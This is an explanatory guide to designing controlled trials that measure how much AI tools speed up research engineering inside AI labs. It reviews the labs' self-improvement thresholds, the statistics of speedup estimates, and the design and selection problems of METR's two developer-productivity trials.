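# How to Run Controlled Trials of AI Speedup on Research Work Inside AI Labs

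## What a speedup trial measures and why labs need one

A speedup trial measures how much faster people finish their work when they may use an AI system than when they may not. Researchers have run such experiments on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff, among others. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls all such experiments "human uplift studies", where uplift is the general word for how much AI help improves what people get done. A lab, meaning a company that builds frontier AI models, can run a trial on its own staff, with its own models, on the work of building the next model.

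Much of that work is research engineering. When someone proposes a change to how a model trains, someone has to write the code, get it running across thousands of chips, find out why the run crashed overnight, build a test that shows whether the change helped, and check whether a bug produced the results. A good part of the week goes on tasks an outsider would hardly recognise as research, such as maintaining data pipelines and freeing up storage. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that AI models already help with experiments, algorithms and coding.

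The speed of this work matters for safety because better models speed up the engineering, and faster engineering brings better models sooner. In its strong form, this loop is called recursive self-improvement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that outsiders struggle to see that rate because most of the research happens inside the labs.

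Labs also have trouble detecting research acceleration. In February Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Part of its evidence was a staff survey, which the nonprofit evaluator METR thought gave little information about the level of risk. Benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research has happened. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Task times should change as soon as staff start working with a new model, which is a major reason to measure them.

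### The thresholds in lab policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework in which reaching some level of research acceleration triggers obligations.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 26, 2026, has a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that, in the definition Zinner quotes, one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts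 for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

People often shorten this to a sustained 2x AI-attributable acceleration, which is slightly stricter than the text because AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. A more harmful misreading is that "doubling" refers to researchers' productivity. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, allowed that reading, but version 3.1, released on April 2, clarified that Anthropic means the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

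The wording seems not to have changed since September 2026, but Anthropic's status under it has. In early November the company warned in its amended prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that it was considering updating the policy. On November 10 it declared the threshold met in a second amendment, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card it published a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Zinner, who relays all this from the filings, found nothing newer on the company's policy page than its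 August risk report. Under the policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity, use AI to monitor that record for threats from people and AI systems, and report on its progress with outside review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to a 2024 baseline. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI would recognise it by either of two signs. The leading sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging sign is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the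 Critical level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This text may be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, though *Path to Astra* shows OpenAI still applying the framework on September 1. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist" and that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. A trial cannot supply the missing definition, but an outside body could help run the trial.

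Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) sets no numerical threshold for acceleration. Its first level covers a model whose use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google recommends a higher grade of security for the weights of such a model. A separate automation level covers a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost, and calls for a still higher grade. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page in late July.

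In its document, Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from a model alone, so a trial has to test the tools as staff use them. Google also allows evidence about its own internal acceleration to count toward the assessment, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Internal trial results would be evidence of this kind.

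### How a trial works

An engineer fixing a stalled data loader would take some amount of time with AI and some amount without. Nobody can observe both, because an engineer who has fixed the loader once knows the answer. The unobserved time is called the counterfactual. A trial gets around this problem by randomly assigning many tasks, or many people, to the conditions being compared, "AI allowed" and "AI not allowed", which are called arms. With enough tasks or people, random assignment makes the arms similar in task difficulty, engineer skill and everything else apart from AI access, including factors nobody thought to record. Any difference in time that is too large for chance to explain then comes from the AI.

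Comparing this year's task times with last year's would mix the effect of AI with the effects of new hires, new chips and rewritten tooling, though it would cost far less than a trial. The tasks have changed too, since engineers with a capable assistant take on jobs they would once have left alone. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speedup came from factors other than AI, according to Zinner, even though it thought its models had become a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the 2025 gain to AI. Comparing the lab's keenest AI users with their colleagues has a similar problem, known as selection bias, because the keen users may already have been faster or had work better suited to AI.

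A trial's estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval. If the organisers reran the trial many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. When the interval includes "no effect", the data do not rule out that AI made no difference. The interval's width depends on how much task times vary and how many tasks there are. Suppose the natural logarithms of task times have a standard deviation of 1 within each arm, which is a wide but plausible spread for engineering work. With 100 tasks in each arm, an estimate of 1.5x has an interval of roughly 1.1x to 2.0x. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 400 in each arm roughly halves the width, giving an interval of about 1.3x to 1.7x.

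Intervals matter a great deal when a policy sets a numerical threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration in Anthropic's model progress at 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, using benchmark scores rather than a trial. That range includes 2x, so it is unclear from this estimate whether progress passed a 2x threshold. An interval also accounts only for chance variation. If staff kept their most AI-friendly tasks out of a trial, the interval would be just as narrow, but around the wrong number.

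### What "speedup" means

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. At 2x the task takes half as long, and below 1x the AI has slowed people down. This does happen, and Paskov and colleagues cite METR's 2025 trial with software developers as a study in which AI access did not improve performance.

Most confusion about speedups comes from percentages. If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the speedup is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, not 0.81x. If they take 18% less time, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x, though many readers would write 1.18x.

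| Time per task with AI | Speedup | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 0.84x | 16% fewer |
| 18% shorter | 1.22x | 22% more |
| 50% shorter | 2x | 100% more |
| 80% shorter | 5x | 400% more |
| 90% shorter | 10x | 900% more |

The last two rows differ by only ten percentage points of time saved, yet the speedup doubles. So when AI saves most of the time, small errors in timing produce large errors in the estimated speedup.

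Averaging speedup ratios can also mislead. If one task takes two hours without AI and one hour with it, and another takes one hour without AI and two hours with it, the speedups are 2x and 0.5x. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25x, although the total is three hours either way. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the times in each arm and convert the difference back into a ratio, which gives 1x here. This method gives long and short tasks equal weight, so a lab that cares about total hours should also report the ratio of total times.

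A trial can measure speedup in elapsed (wall-clock) time or in active human time, which leaves out the hours when only the machine is running. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand. With AI, the engineer spends one hour writing instructions and checking the result, and the AI works alone for three. The speedup is 4x in active human time but 1x in elapsed time. Both numbers are correct, but OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to wall-clock time, so a lab that reports only active human time could look much closer to such a threshold than it is.

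### A task, a person, a lab

People use "speedup" to mean three different quantities, and the gap between each and the next is larger than it looks.

The first is speedup on one task. This is what a trial measures.

The second is a person's total output. If AI makes coding twice as fast and coding fills 40% of an engineer's week, the same week's work takes 80% of the time (60% for everything else plus 20% for coding), so output rises by a factor of 1.25. Even if coding took no time, the factor could not pass 1.67 unless the rest of the job also got faster. In practice, people also shift toward work that AI does well. This raises the number of tasks they finish, but some of the added tasks have little value, such as dashboards that nobody would have built before and few people will open. A trial can measure total output if it assigns each person to one condition for weeks and has some way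 of valuing what they produce, but most trials are not designed this way.

The third quantity is the lab's rate of progress, which is what Anthropic's doubling refers to. Faster engineers increase it only to the extent that engineering was holding the lab back. If they were already waiting for chips to run experiments, they may just start waiting sooner. Task speedup can also understate the gain in the lab's progress, because AI agents that run experiments unattended overnight add to that progress without speeding up any person's task. No trial inside the lab can measure this quantity, because both arms share the same computing budget and discoveries, and the lab is a single unit. Randomizing it would require a second, identical lab that did without AI.

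Task-level results still constrain claims about the third quantity, the lab's overall progress. If a broad, unbiased sample of research tasks showed a 1.1x speedup, anyone claiming that AI had doubled the lab's progress would have to explain what else produced the gain, perhaps autonomous agents. A 5x speedup would make a doubling more plausible but would not prove it. Of the thresholds, a trial comes closest to testing OpenAI's High level, because that level concerns how much AI helps each researcher. However, OpenAI does not say how large a speedup would be equivalent to having a mid-career assistant.

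### Five choices in the design

A lab running a speedup trial has to decide which tasks to include, which is difficult when staff can decline to do a task without AI. It also has to decide how long the trial runs. Weeks of normal work include learning, planning and the slow jobs that matter most, but they are harder to control than an afternoon's exercise. Engineers in the no-AI arm also review code that colleagues wrote with AI and use tools that AI helped build, and this spillover shrinks or distorts the measured difference between the arms. Paskov and colleagues class spillover as a threat to internal validity, meaning whether a study identifies cause and effect within its own setting. Finally, the lab has to decide how to count quality, since a fast answer that someone else must repair next month takes more time than the trial recorded.

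The last is repetition, because a result applies only to one model and one set of tools, and both may change before the analysis is finished. Labs have little public experience to draw on. Of the 16 experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed, only one worked at an AI company, and the interviewees did not expect three of the 16 studies they discussed to be published. A new rule at Anthropic may also complicate the timing. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on November 30. A trial on live research work would presumably fall under that rule, so its first results for any new model would come at least two weeks after the model arrives.

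## When chance decides which tasks may use AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the trial that most later arguments about AI speedup start from. It used task-level randomization, in which chance decides for each task whether the person may use AI, so everyone works in both arms. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and isn't a sound estimate for current models, but a lab planning its own trial could reasonably start from the same design.

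### How METR ran it

The 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code. They knew these projects very well, having contributed for five years and made 1,500 changes on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that could have tempted them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

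Each developer first listed real work they wanted to do, such as bug fixes and new features. METR asked them to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip means that the two arms contain the same kind of work. This avoids a problem in several earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it writes wordier code and makes it easy to split one change into three.

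On tasks in the AI arm, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI but could still use ordinary search engines. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI. Developers prompted no AI in about 16% of the AI-arm screen recordings that METR's labellers reviewed. For a lab, access is the more useful thing to measure, since its engineers also choose when to use AI.

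The developers worked through their lists in whatever order they preferred and usually recorded their screens. Another contributor typically reviewed each finished change, and the developer fixed whatever the reviewer objected to. Developers then reported the time they had spent before and after review, counting only active human time, so a three-day wait for a review followed by 20 minutes of fixes would count as 20 minutes. They finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

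### From task times to an estimate

A plain comparison of average times has the AI arm taking 34% longer. But the coin had happened to send slightly harder tasks to that arm. Before the flip, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of that size arises easily by chance, and it still inflates the comparison. Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression:

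log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The terms α and δ describe how forecasts translate into real times, and ε covers everything else, such as a bug that was harder to fix than it looked. β measures the effect of AI. The time with AI divided by the time without it is e^β, so the speedup is the inverse, e^(−β).

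The regression uses the logarithm of task time because AI is more likely to change that time by a proportion than by a fixed number of minutes. If an assistant saves a fifth of the time, it saves six minutes on a half-hour task and an hour on a five-hour one, but the logarithm falls by the same amount in both cases. Logarithms also limit the influence of the few very long tasks. Without them, one nine-hour debugging session could outweigh a dozen ordinary tasks.

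The analysis includes the forecast because most of the variation in task times has nothing to do with AI. Tasks differ in size, and developers can partly predict which will take longer. In this trial the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6. If it was similar on the logarithmic scale, the forecast accounts for about a third of the variation, and adjusting for it narrows the interval about as much as running 50% more tasks would. The adjustment introduces no bias, because developers wrote their forecasts before the coin flip.

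The leftover standard deviation of the log times, calculated from the published interval, was about 0.6. If it had been 1, as in the earlier worked example, the same 246 tasks would have given an interval from roughly 7% less time to 53% more, and METR could not have distinguished a slowdown from no effect.

Randomizing by task also lets each person serve as their own comparison. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one unusually quick person in either group could have moved the result a lot, and 16 people are too few for chance to even that out. With task-level randomization, a quick developer's speed affects both arms. Quick developers also tend to forecast shorter times, which may be why adding a separate term for each developer explained little more. Becker and colleagues left that term out of their main analysis.

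Four invented tasks show the arithmetic.

| Task | AI | Forecast without AI | Actual time | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash | allowed | 50 min | 75 min | 1.50 |
| Add an export feature | allowed | 150 min | 180 min | 1.20 |
| Rename a setting | not allowed | 40 min | 40 min | 1.00 |
| Rewrite a parser | not allowed | 120 min | 150 min | 1.25 |

The AI tasks took 255 minutes in total, 34% longer than the 190 minutes for the others, but they also had longer forecasts. Dividing each time by its forecast adjusts for this. The logarithms of the last column are 0.405 and 0.182 in the AI arm, which average 0.294, and 0 and 0.223 in the other arm, which average 0.112. The difference, 0.182, is β. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of 1.20, so AI made tasks take 20% longer, a speedup of 0.83x. Fitting the full regression to these four rows gives the same answer because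 δ is exactly 1 here, meaning that a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average. In real data δ can differ from 1, and the regression estimates it along with β.

### What METR measured and what people felt

In the real trial, β was about 0.17, meaning tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). As a speedup, that is 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x). METR had also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

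| Source of the estimate | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the coin flip | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The result in the fourth row should worry a lab. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and afterwards the developers thought it had taken about 80. Although they had done the work themselves, often with a screen recorder running, they overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Staff surveys are the easiest evidence for a lab to collect, and Anthropic has relied partly on one.

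Dividing every survey answer by 1.5 would be a mistake. That ratio comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and the bias could shrink, grow or change direction with other tools. The developers also gave their final estimate from memory, as a single figure for the whole trial, whereas they had made their forecasts task by task. A lab that runs a trial could ask engineers for an estimate right after each task and compare those estimates with the measured speedup. It would then know how much to trust its own surveys, at least for that model.

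The developers misjudged how much AI would help overall, but they ranked the tasks roughly correctly. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast gain rose, and AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest gains.

### Why AI slowed them down

The slowdown is surprising because developers could choose not to use AI on tasks that allowed it. Anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down should have stopped using it, so they probably did not notice. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

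Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was the overoptimism just described. The other four concern how well AI suited these developers and their projects. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar. The projects were large and old. Much of what a contributor needed to know, such as why one strange line must stay for backwards compatibility, was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a task, then discarded the result and did the task by hand.

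The paper also finds evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, most of which concern how the trial was run. Developers who used similar editors in both arms still took 24% longer with AI, so the unfamiliar Cursor editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. Cheating was rare, with three instances of AI use in 54 labelled recordings of no-AI tasks. Developers who abandoned none of their assigned tasks showed a 21% slowdown. Timing the work from screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end, METR filled in the review time with an average, and even extreme assumptions about those tasks kept the estimated slowdown between 14% and 23%.

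These checks make it hard to attribute the result to poor record-keeping. The comparisons between kinds of developer or kinds of task are much weaker because each uses only a small part of the data, and the paper calls them suggestive. It leaves open ten possible explanations for the result. For instance, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour in the AI arm, which could mean that they did more work or that the AI's code was wordy. The difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16).

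### Objections

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling this a randomized controlled trial because it has no separate control group and the same 16 people received both treatments. This objection is mostly about terminology, since the coin flips randomly split the tasks into two groups. His concern about task order is stronger, because developers saw their assignments before choosing what to do first. People tire during a session and get better at a new tool with practice, so the order can affect the results. For example, a developer who did the no-AI tasks while fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening would make AI look slower than it is. METR heard of nobody doing this but could not rule it out. A lab can avoid much of this problem by having engineers set the task order first and learn whether each task allows AI only when they start it.

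Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same AI effect for everyone and independent errors. The first assumption does little harm because the coin flip lets β estimate an average effect even when individual effects differ, though that average combines the roughly three quarters of developers whom AI slowed with others it sped up. If the errors are dependent, the interval can be too narrow. Becker and colleagues tried methods that allow for dependence within each developer's tasks and got similar intervals, though resampling the developers as well as their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. The lower end of the main interval was only 2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

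Having only sixteen developers also makes it hard to generalize to others. The main interval concerns the tasks of these particular developers, and any conclusion about other developers requires treating the sixteen as a sample, which is much less certain. METR agrees that its setting was unusual and warns against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Some lab work does resemble METR's setting, such as maintaining a training system that the same people have built up over years, but writing a throwaway script to plot a result does not.

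Critics also argued that the developers were beginners with the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. If lack of practice were the main problem, the slowdown should have faded with experience, but leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks changed little, and developers who already knew Cursor did about as badly. The paper identified one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor, who was faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours before the study, but was slower with AI. The average effect for these two is roughly zero. The learning curve could still be longer than 50 hours, but two people are too few to tell.

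One participant, who maintains a project that rebuilds much of a web browser in JavaScript, has since published an account of the experience. An optimization task forecast at 30 minutes took over four hours with AI, as did a batch of tests forecast at one hour. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions and had trouble implementing web standards from their written specifications. The maintainer doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown and found it unsurprising in hindsight. The maintainer also reported staying focused while the screen recorder was running. If recording makes people work harder than usual when they have no AI to wait for, a trial will understate how much AI helps people on their ordinary, more distracted days. METR's checks do not settle whether this happened.

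A later reanalysis treated the trial as one of many that could have been run with different people and projects. It used estimates from medicine and economics of how much results differ between repeated trials. On those estimates, the average effect across possible repeats could be between 55% less time and 193% more, and the probability that AI slows people down on average was between 66% and 79%. Since there was only one trial, the width of that range comes almost entirely from the estimates taken from other fields. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust the 19% slowdown as a general fact about AI, but it gives no evidence that METR mismeasured these developers.

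The models have also changed. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus existed. A year later, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes material acceleration from recent models. The size of the gain remained unclear because many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI, which undermined the follow-up trial.

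### What carries over to a lab

Most of the procedure would work inside a lab with few changes, including the task list written in advance, the forecasts, the late coin flip and the regression. A lab could improve on METR's record-keeping, since it can log every call its staff make to a model. It would first have to define "no AI". METR banned autocomplete based on language models and allowed search engines, but lab staff may also rely on bots that review code or sort failing tests. The definition will affect the measured speedup, so the lab needs to use the same one in every trial.

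Dependence between tasks is a harder problem. METR only took developers whose projects offered a list of relatively independent jobs. In a lab, an engineer's week might consist of rewriting a data loader, launching a training run that uses it, and finding out why the training loss spikes halfway through. Suppose a coin flip assigns the first job to the AI arm and the third to the no-AI arm. The engineer now has to debug AI-written code they have only skimmed, without AI's help. The extra time counts against the no-AI arm although AI caused it. If the assignments are reversed, the engineer writes the loader by hand, understands it well, and debugs faster as a result, but the time saved is attributed to AI. Both kinds of carryover make AI look better than it is. The lab can avoid them by flipping the coin once for the whole chain of jobs, but then it has fewer independent units and a wider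 confidence interval for the same hours of work.

Measuring only active human time causes a different distortion, because it leaves out the hours a run spends waiting for chips and training. AI makes it easy to launch four runs where a careful person would have launched one. This saves the engineer time but lengthens the queue for everyone, including colleagues working on no-AI tasks. A lab should therefore record chip-hours and elapsed time for each task alongside active time.

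Active time is getting harder to measure. In the follow-up trial, METR found that developers struggled to report their hours when they used agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A lab could use editor logs or screen recordings to assign each minute to the task on the engineer's screen, but this would misassign the time an engineer spends thinking about one task while looking at another.

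Research tasks also lack a clear finish. An open-source change is done when the project accepts it, but "find out why the score dropped" can take an hour or go on indefinitely. The lab would have to write down a stopping point before the coin flip, such as a plot comparing the two runs. Time forecasts will probably be less accurate than in METR's trial, where developers were predicting small fixes to code they had known for years. A lab can measure the difference before committing to a trial by having a few engineers forecast a month of ordinary work and comparing the forecasts with the time each task took.

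## When people will not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and nearly the same design as the first. It failed in a way that any AI lab should expect in its own trials. METR collected data from 57 people on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of the 57 had taken part in the first trial, and the others came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recent. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150.

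The tools had changed more than the study's design. Many developers now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write, run and fix code for long stretches without supervision.

| Developers | Time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

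Both intervals include zero effect. The 19% increase in time is for all sixteen original developers, while the 18% decrease is for only the ten who returned, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the returning developers changed. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the gap between returning and new developers is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

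METR published these numbers in February 2026 and called them "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect on developers. Its main reason was that the people and tasks AI would help most were probably missing.

### What stayed out of the trial

Developers who joined the trial had to do about half of the work they submitted without AI. A growing share refused, even though METR offered to pay them to work on tasks they chose. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. If the people who expect the most from AI also gain the most from it, their refusal lowers the estimated speedup. METR can't check whether they do gain more, because it has no task times from the people who refused.

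Others joined but withheld some of their work. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

Suppose an engineer has 100 tasks. AI speeds up 60 of them by 1.2x and the other 40 by 3x. The average speedup, taken on logarithms as before, is the geometric mean, 1.2^0.6 × 3^0.4 = 1.73x. If the engineer withholds half of the 3x tasks from the trial, 80 tasks remain, a quarter of them at 3x, and the measured speedup is 1.2^0.75 × 3^0.25 = 1.51x.

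| 3x tasks withheld | Tasks submitted | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.73x |
| Half | 80 | 1.51x |
| Three quarters | 70 | 1.37x |
| All | 60 | 1.20x |

Randomization cannot correct for the tasks an engineer withholds, because the engineer drops them before the coin flip. Both arms are missing the same kinds of tasks, so the comparison is valid for the submitted tasks but not for the engineer's job as a whole. The survey counted developers, not tasks, so it does not show how many tasks went missing. METR thinks only a minority did, which limits the bias, though the missing data probably include work by the most active AI users.

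Developers were already holding tasks back in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended projects that were hard to describe neatly. The 19% slowdown the trial measured may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic, even for early 2025.

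Unfinished tasks cause a separate problem because they drop out after random assignment, so the two arms no longer contain the same kind of work. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when it was assigned to the no-AI arm, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the no-AI tasks that take longest, the trial will underestimate the speedup from AI. If task times varied as much around the forecasts as in METR's first trial, and engineers abandoned the slowest tenth of their no-AI tasks, the typical no-AI time would drop by about 11%, and a true speedup of 1.5x would show up as 1.33x. A lab can limit this bias by recording the hours spent before someone gives up and entering the task as, for example, "at least five hours". It can then analyze the times with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to include patients who are still alive when a study ends.

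Reluctant staff may also use AI on tasks where the trial forbids it, which statisticians call non-compliance. The safest analysis keeps every task in its randomly assigned arm, whatever the engineer did. Moving the rule-breaking tasks to the AI arm would let engineers' choices about which tasks needed AI affect the comparison. But keeping them in place dilutes the measured effect. If engineers use AI on every AI-arm task and on one in five no-AI tasks, a true 2x speedup would be measured as 2^0.8, or 1.74x. Dividing the logarithm of the measured speedup by 0.8, the difference in AI use between the arms, recovers the 2x, provided assignment affected task times only by changing whether people used AI. If the speedup varies between tasks, the corrected number describes only the tasks where assignment determined whether the engineer used AI, which excludes those where the engineer would have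 used it regardless.

The lower pay probably increased refusals, since money compensates people for giving up a tool they like. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. Because both the tools and the pay changed between the two trials, we can't tell how much of the reluctance came from each.

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect. That is reasonable for time spent on work developers would like to do with AI, but not necessarily for the value of that work, because some developers said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had agents. In a note on such substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, which people would do in a day without AI, from uplift on new tasks, which they choose because AI is available, and distinguishes both from uplift in value. For example, an agent might take an hour to write a full set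 of tests for a script that the team will delete next week. Writing them by hand could take two days, so the speedup would be 16x on work nobody would otherwise have done. Tasks like this push a measured speedup above the real gain, whereas withheld tasks push it below.

### Counting hours when several agents run at once

Timing a task was fairly easy when one person worked on one thing. Suppose an engineer starts three agents at nine o'clock, each on a task that would have taken three hours by hand. The engineer spends 20 minutes in total checking on each task, and all three are finished by eleven.

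If the engineer records two hours for each task, because each ran from nine until eleven, the speedup is 1.5x. If the engineer counts only the 20 minutes of attention each task received, it is 9x. Dividing the nine hours' worth of work by the two hours it took to finish everything gives 4.5x. All three figures are arithmetically correct, and a trial that lets participants choose how to report their time will mix them.

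The direction of the error depends on what people do while they wait. Recording the full two hours for every task counts the same two hours three times and makes AI look slower than it is. The 9x figure assumes that the engineer used the spare hour productively. If the engineer spent it on email, or on regaining focus after each interruption, 9x is too high. METR listed the problem among the less severe ones, but it also said its time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several agents concurrently, which heavy users at a lab do all day.

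Randomizing by task creates another problem, because an engineer may work on a no-AI task while an agent works on an AI task. Interruptions from the agent then add to the time recorded for the no-AI task. A lab could prevent this by keeping AI and no-AI tasks in separate half-days and recording total working time for each half-day as well as for each task. This makes the tasks less independent, since the engineer's tiredness or distraction can affect every task in the same half-day, but the hours recorded for tasks add up to the hours worked.

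### A rough attempt to fill the gap

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how much the missing tasks and people might matter. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. Tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour took 12% less time, compared with 5% less for the rest. In a model that let the effect differ between developers, the developer who gained most took 25% less time.

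To simulate the missing data, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were absent, and that the absent ones resembled the high end of what METR observed. For tasks, it averaged the overall 6% time reduction with a figure about seven points higher. For developers, it averaged the top developer's 25% with a figure seven points higher. The midpoint of those two averages is a time reduction of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

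TFD warns that no calculation of this kind can correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing observations. The post gives no intervals, and its author chose values that lean toward high speedups. For example, the author arrived at the one-hour cutoff by experimenting with cutoffs that gave larger differences. TFD does not offer 20% as a best guess.

Even as a scenario, the number could be too high or too low. The assumption that half of all tasks were missing looks too strong, because the evidence is only that up to half of the developers withheld some tasks. But the developer who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without was describing a 10x difference, far larger than anything TFD estimated. The 12% result may be more informative. It agrees with the first trial, where developers could roughly tell which tasks AI would help with, but it is small.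 Tasks with large forecast savings went only 1.14x faster. If the withheld tasks resembled them, which the data can't show, selection would explain little of METR's modest result.

### METR's six alternatives, applied to a lab

METR had open-source developers in mind when it proposed six other ways to study productivity. Some of the six suit a lab better than others when nearly everyone there uses AI daily.

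A lab can keep the AI-free arm by running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. An engineer who would refuse to do half their work without AI for three months may agree to it for three days. For a lab that wants a comparison with no AI on real tasks, this is probably the best of the six options. However, three days is too short to include long jobs, such as tracing an instability through several training runs.

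Randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, removes the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since they risk losing AI entirely. The design also detects effects less reliably than task-level randomization. If a lab relied on volunteers, it would mostly recruit people who don't mind working without AI, rather than the people it needs to study. The design therefore makes sense only if the lab assigns people instead of asking for volunteers.

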